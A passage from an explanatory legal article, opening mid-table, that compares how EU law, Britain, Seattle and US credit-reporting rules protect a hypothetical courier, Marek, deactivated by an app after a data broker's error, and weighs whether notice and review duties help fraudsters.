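|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Italy, Lithuania or Slovakia | A person must take the decision | Reasons the same day, a review within two weeks, and GDPR rights | Yes, if that person looks beyond the score |
| Another EU country | Software may not decide alone, unless an exception applies | Human intervention, a copy of the data and a correction, each normally within a month | Only if the app obeys the ban; otherwise his rent is due first |
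| Britain | No general ban | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | Probably too late for the missed payment |
| Seattle | 14 days' notice, except for serious misconduct | An internal appeal | Yes, if he traces the error within 14 days |
| Most of the United States, as an employee | A copy of the broker's report | A check by the broker, normally within 30 days | Yes, if the employer waits for the check |
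| Most of the United States, as a contractor | Usually nothing | The same check by the broker | No |

The American rows apply only if the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the broker, which some data brokers dispute. Seattle's notice and the American employee's copy of the report have an advantage over the European ban because they give the information to Marek, who knows he never made the claim. But they depend on him acting quickly. The European ban protects even people who never open their post, provided the company obeys it or a regulator catches the violation.

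### Do these duties protect fraudsters?

Every duty to warn, explain or listen also helps people who are guilty. A courier who invents deliveries could use 14 days' notice to invent many more, and a detailed explanation could show other couriers how to avoid detection. Speed matters most when a thief takes over an account. The directive's Article 10 covers temporary restrictions as well as closures, so an app that detects a hijacked courier account at night seems to need a person on duty before it can lock the account.

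Lawmakers have already made exceptions for many urgent cases, such as Seattle's for serious misconduct. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can usually act without advance notice if it sends its reasons at the same time. Under the GDPR, states can limit people's access to data to protect a criminal investigation. Article 10 has no such exception for hijacked accounts, so an app may have to pay for night staff. A better rule would let software lock an account for a few hours and require a person to decide whether to keep it locked.

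Marek's case wasn't urgent. His score fell because of an old insurance claim, not his recent deliveries, so the app could have waited a few days for his answer with little risk. There was even less reason for it to withhold his €600, since nobody had questioned the deliveries he made to earn it.

The US Supreme Court faced the same objection in *Goldberg*. New York argued that hearings would force it to keep paying welfare to people who weren't entitled to it and might never repay it. The majority answered that the city could limit the cost by holding hearings promptly. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, predicted that governments would respond by investigating new applicants exhaustively before paying them anything, which would make people in real need wait longer.

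Apps could react in the same way, by checking new couriers more strictly because existing ones are harder to remove. The broker's error might then stop Marek from getting the work. That would be less sudden than losing an income he relied on, but he would be less likely to find out why, since companies often turn applicants down. In the EU he could at least ask why, as the rejected applicants in the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases did.
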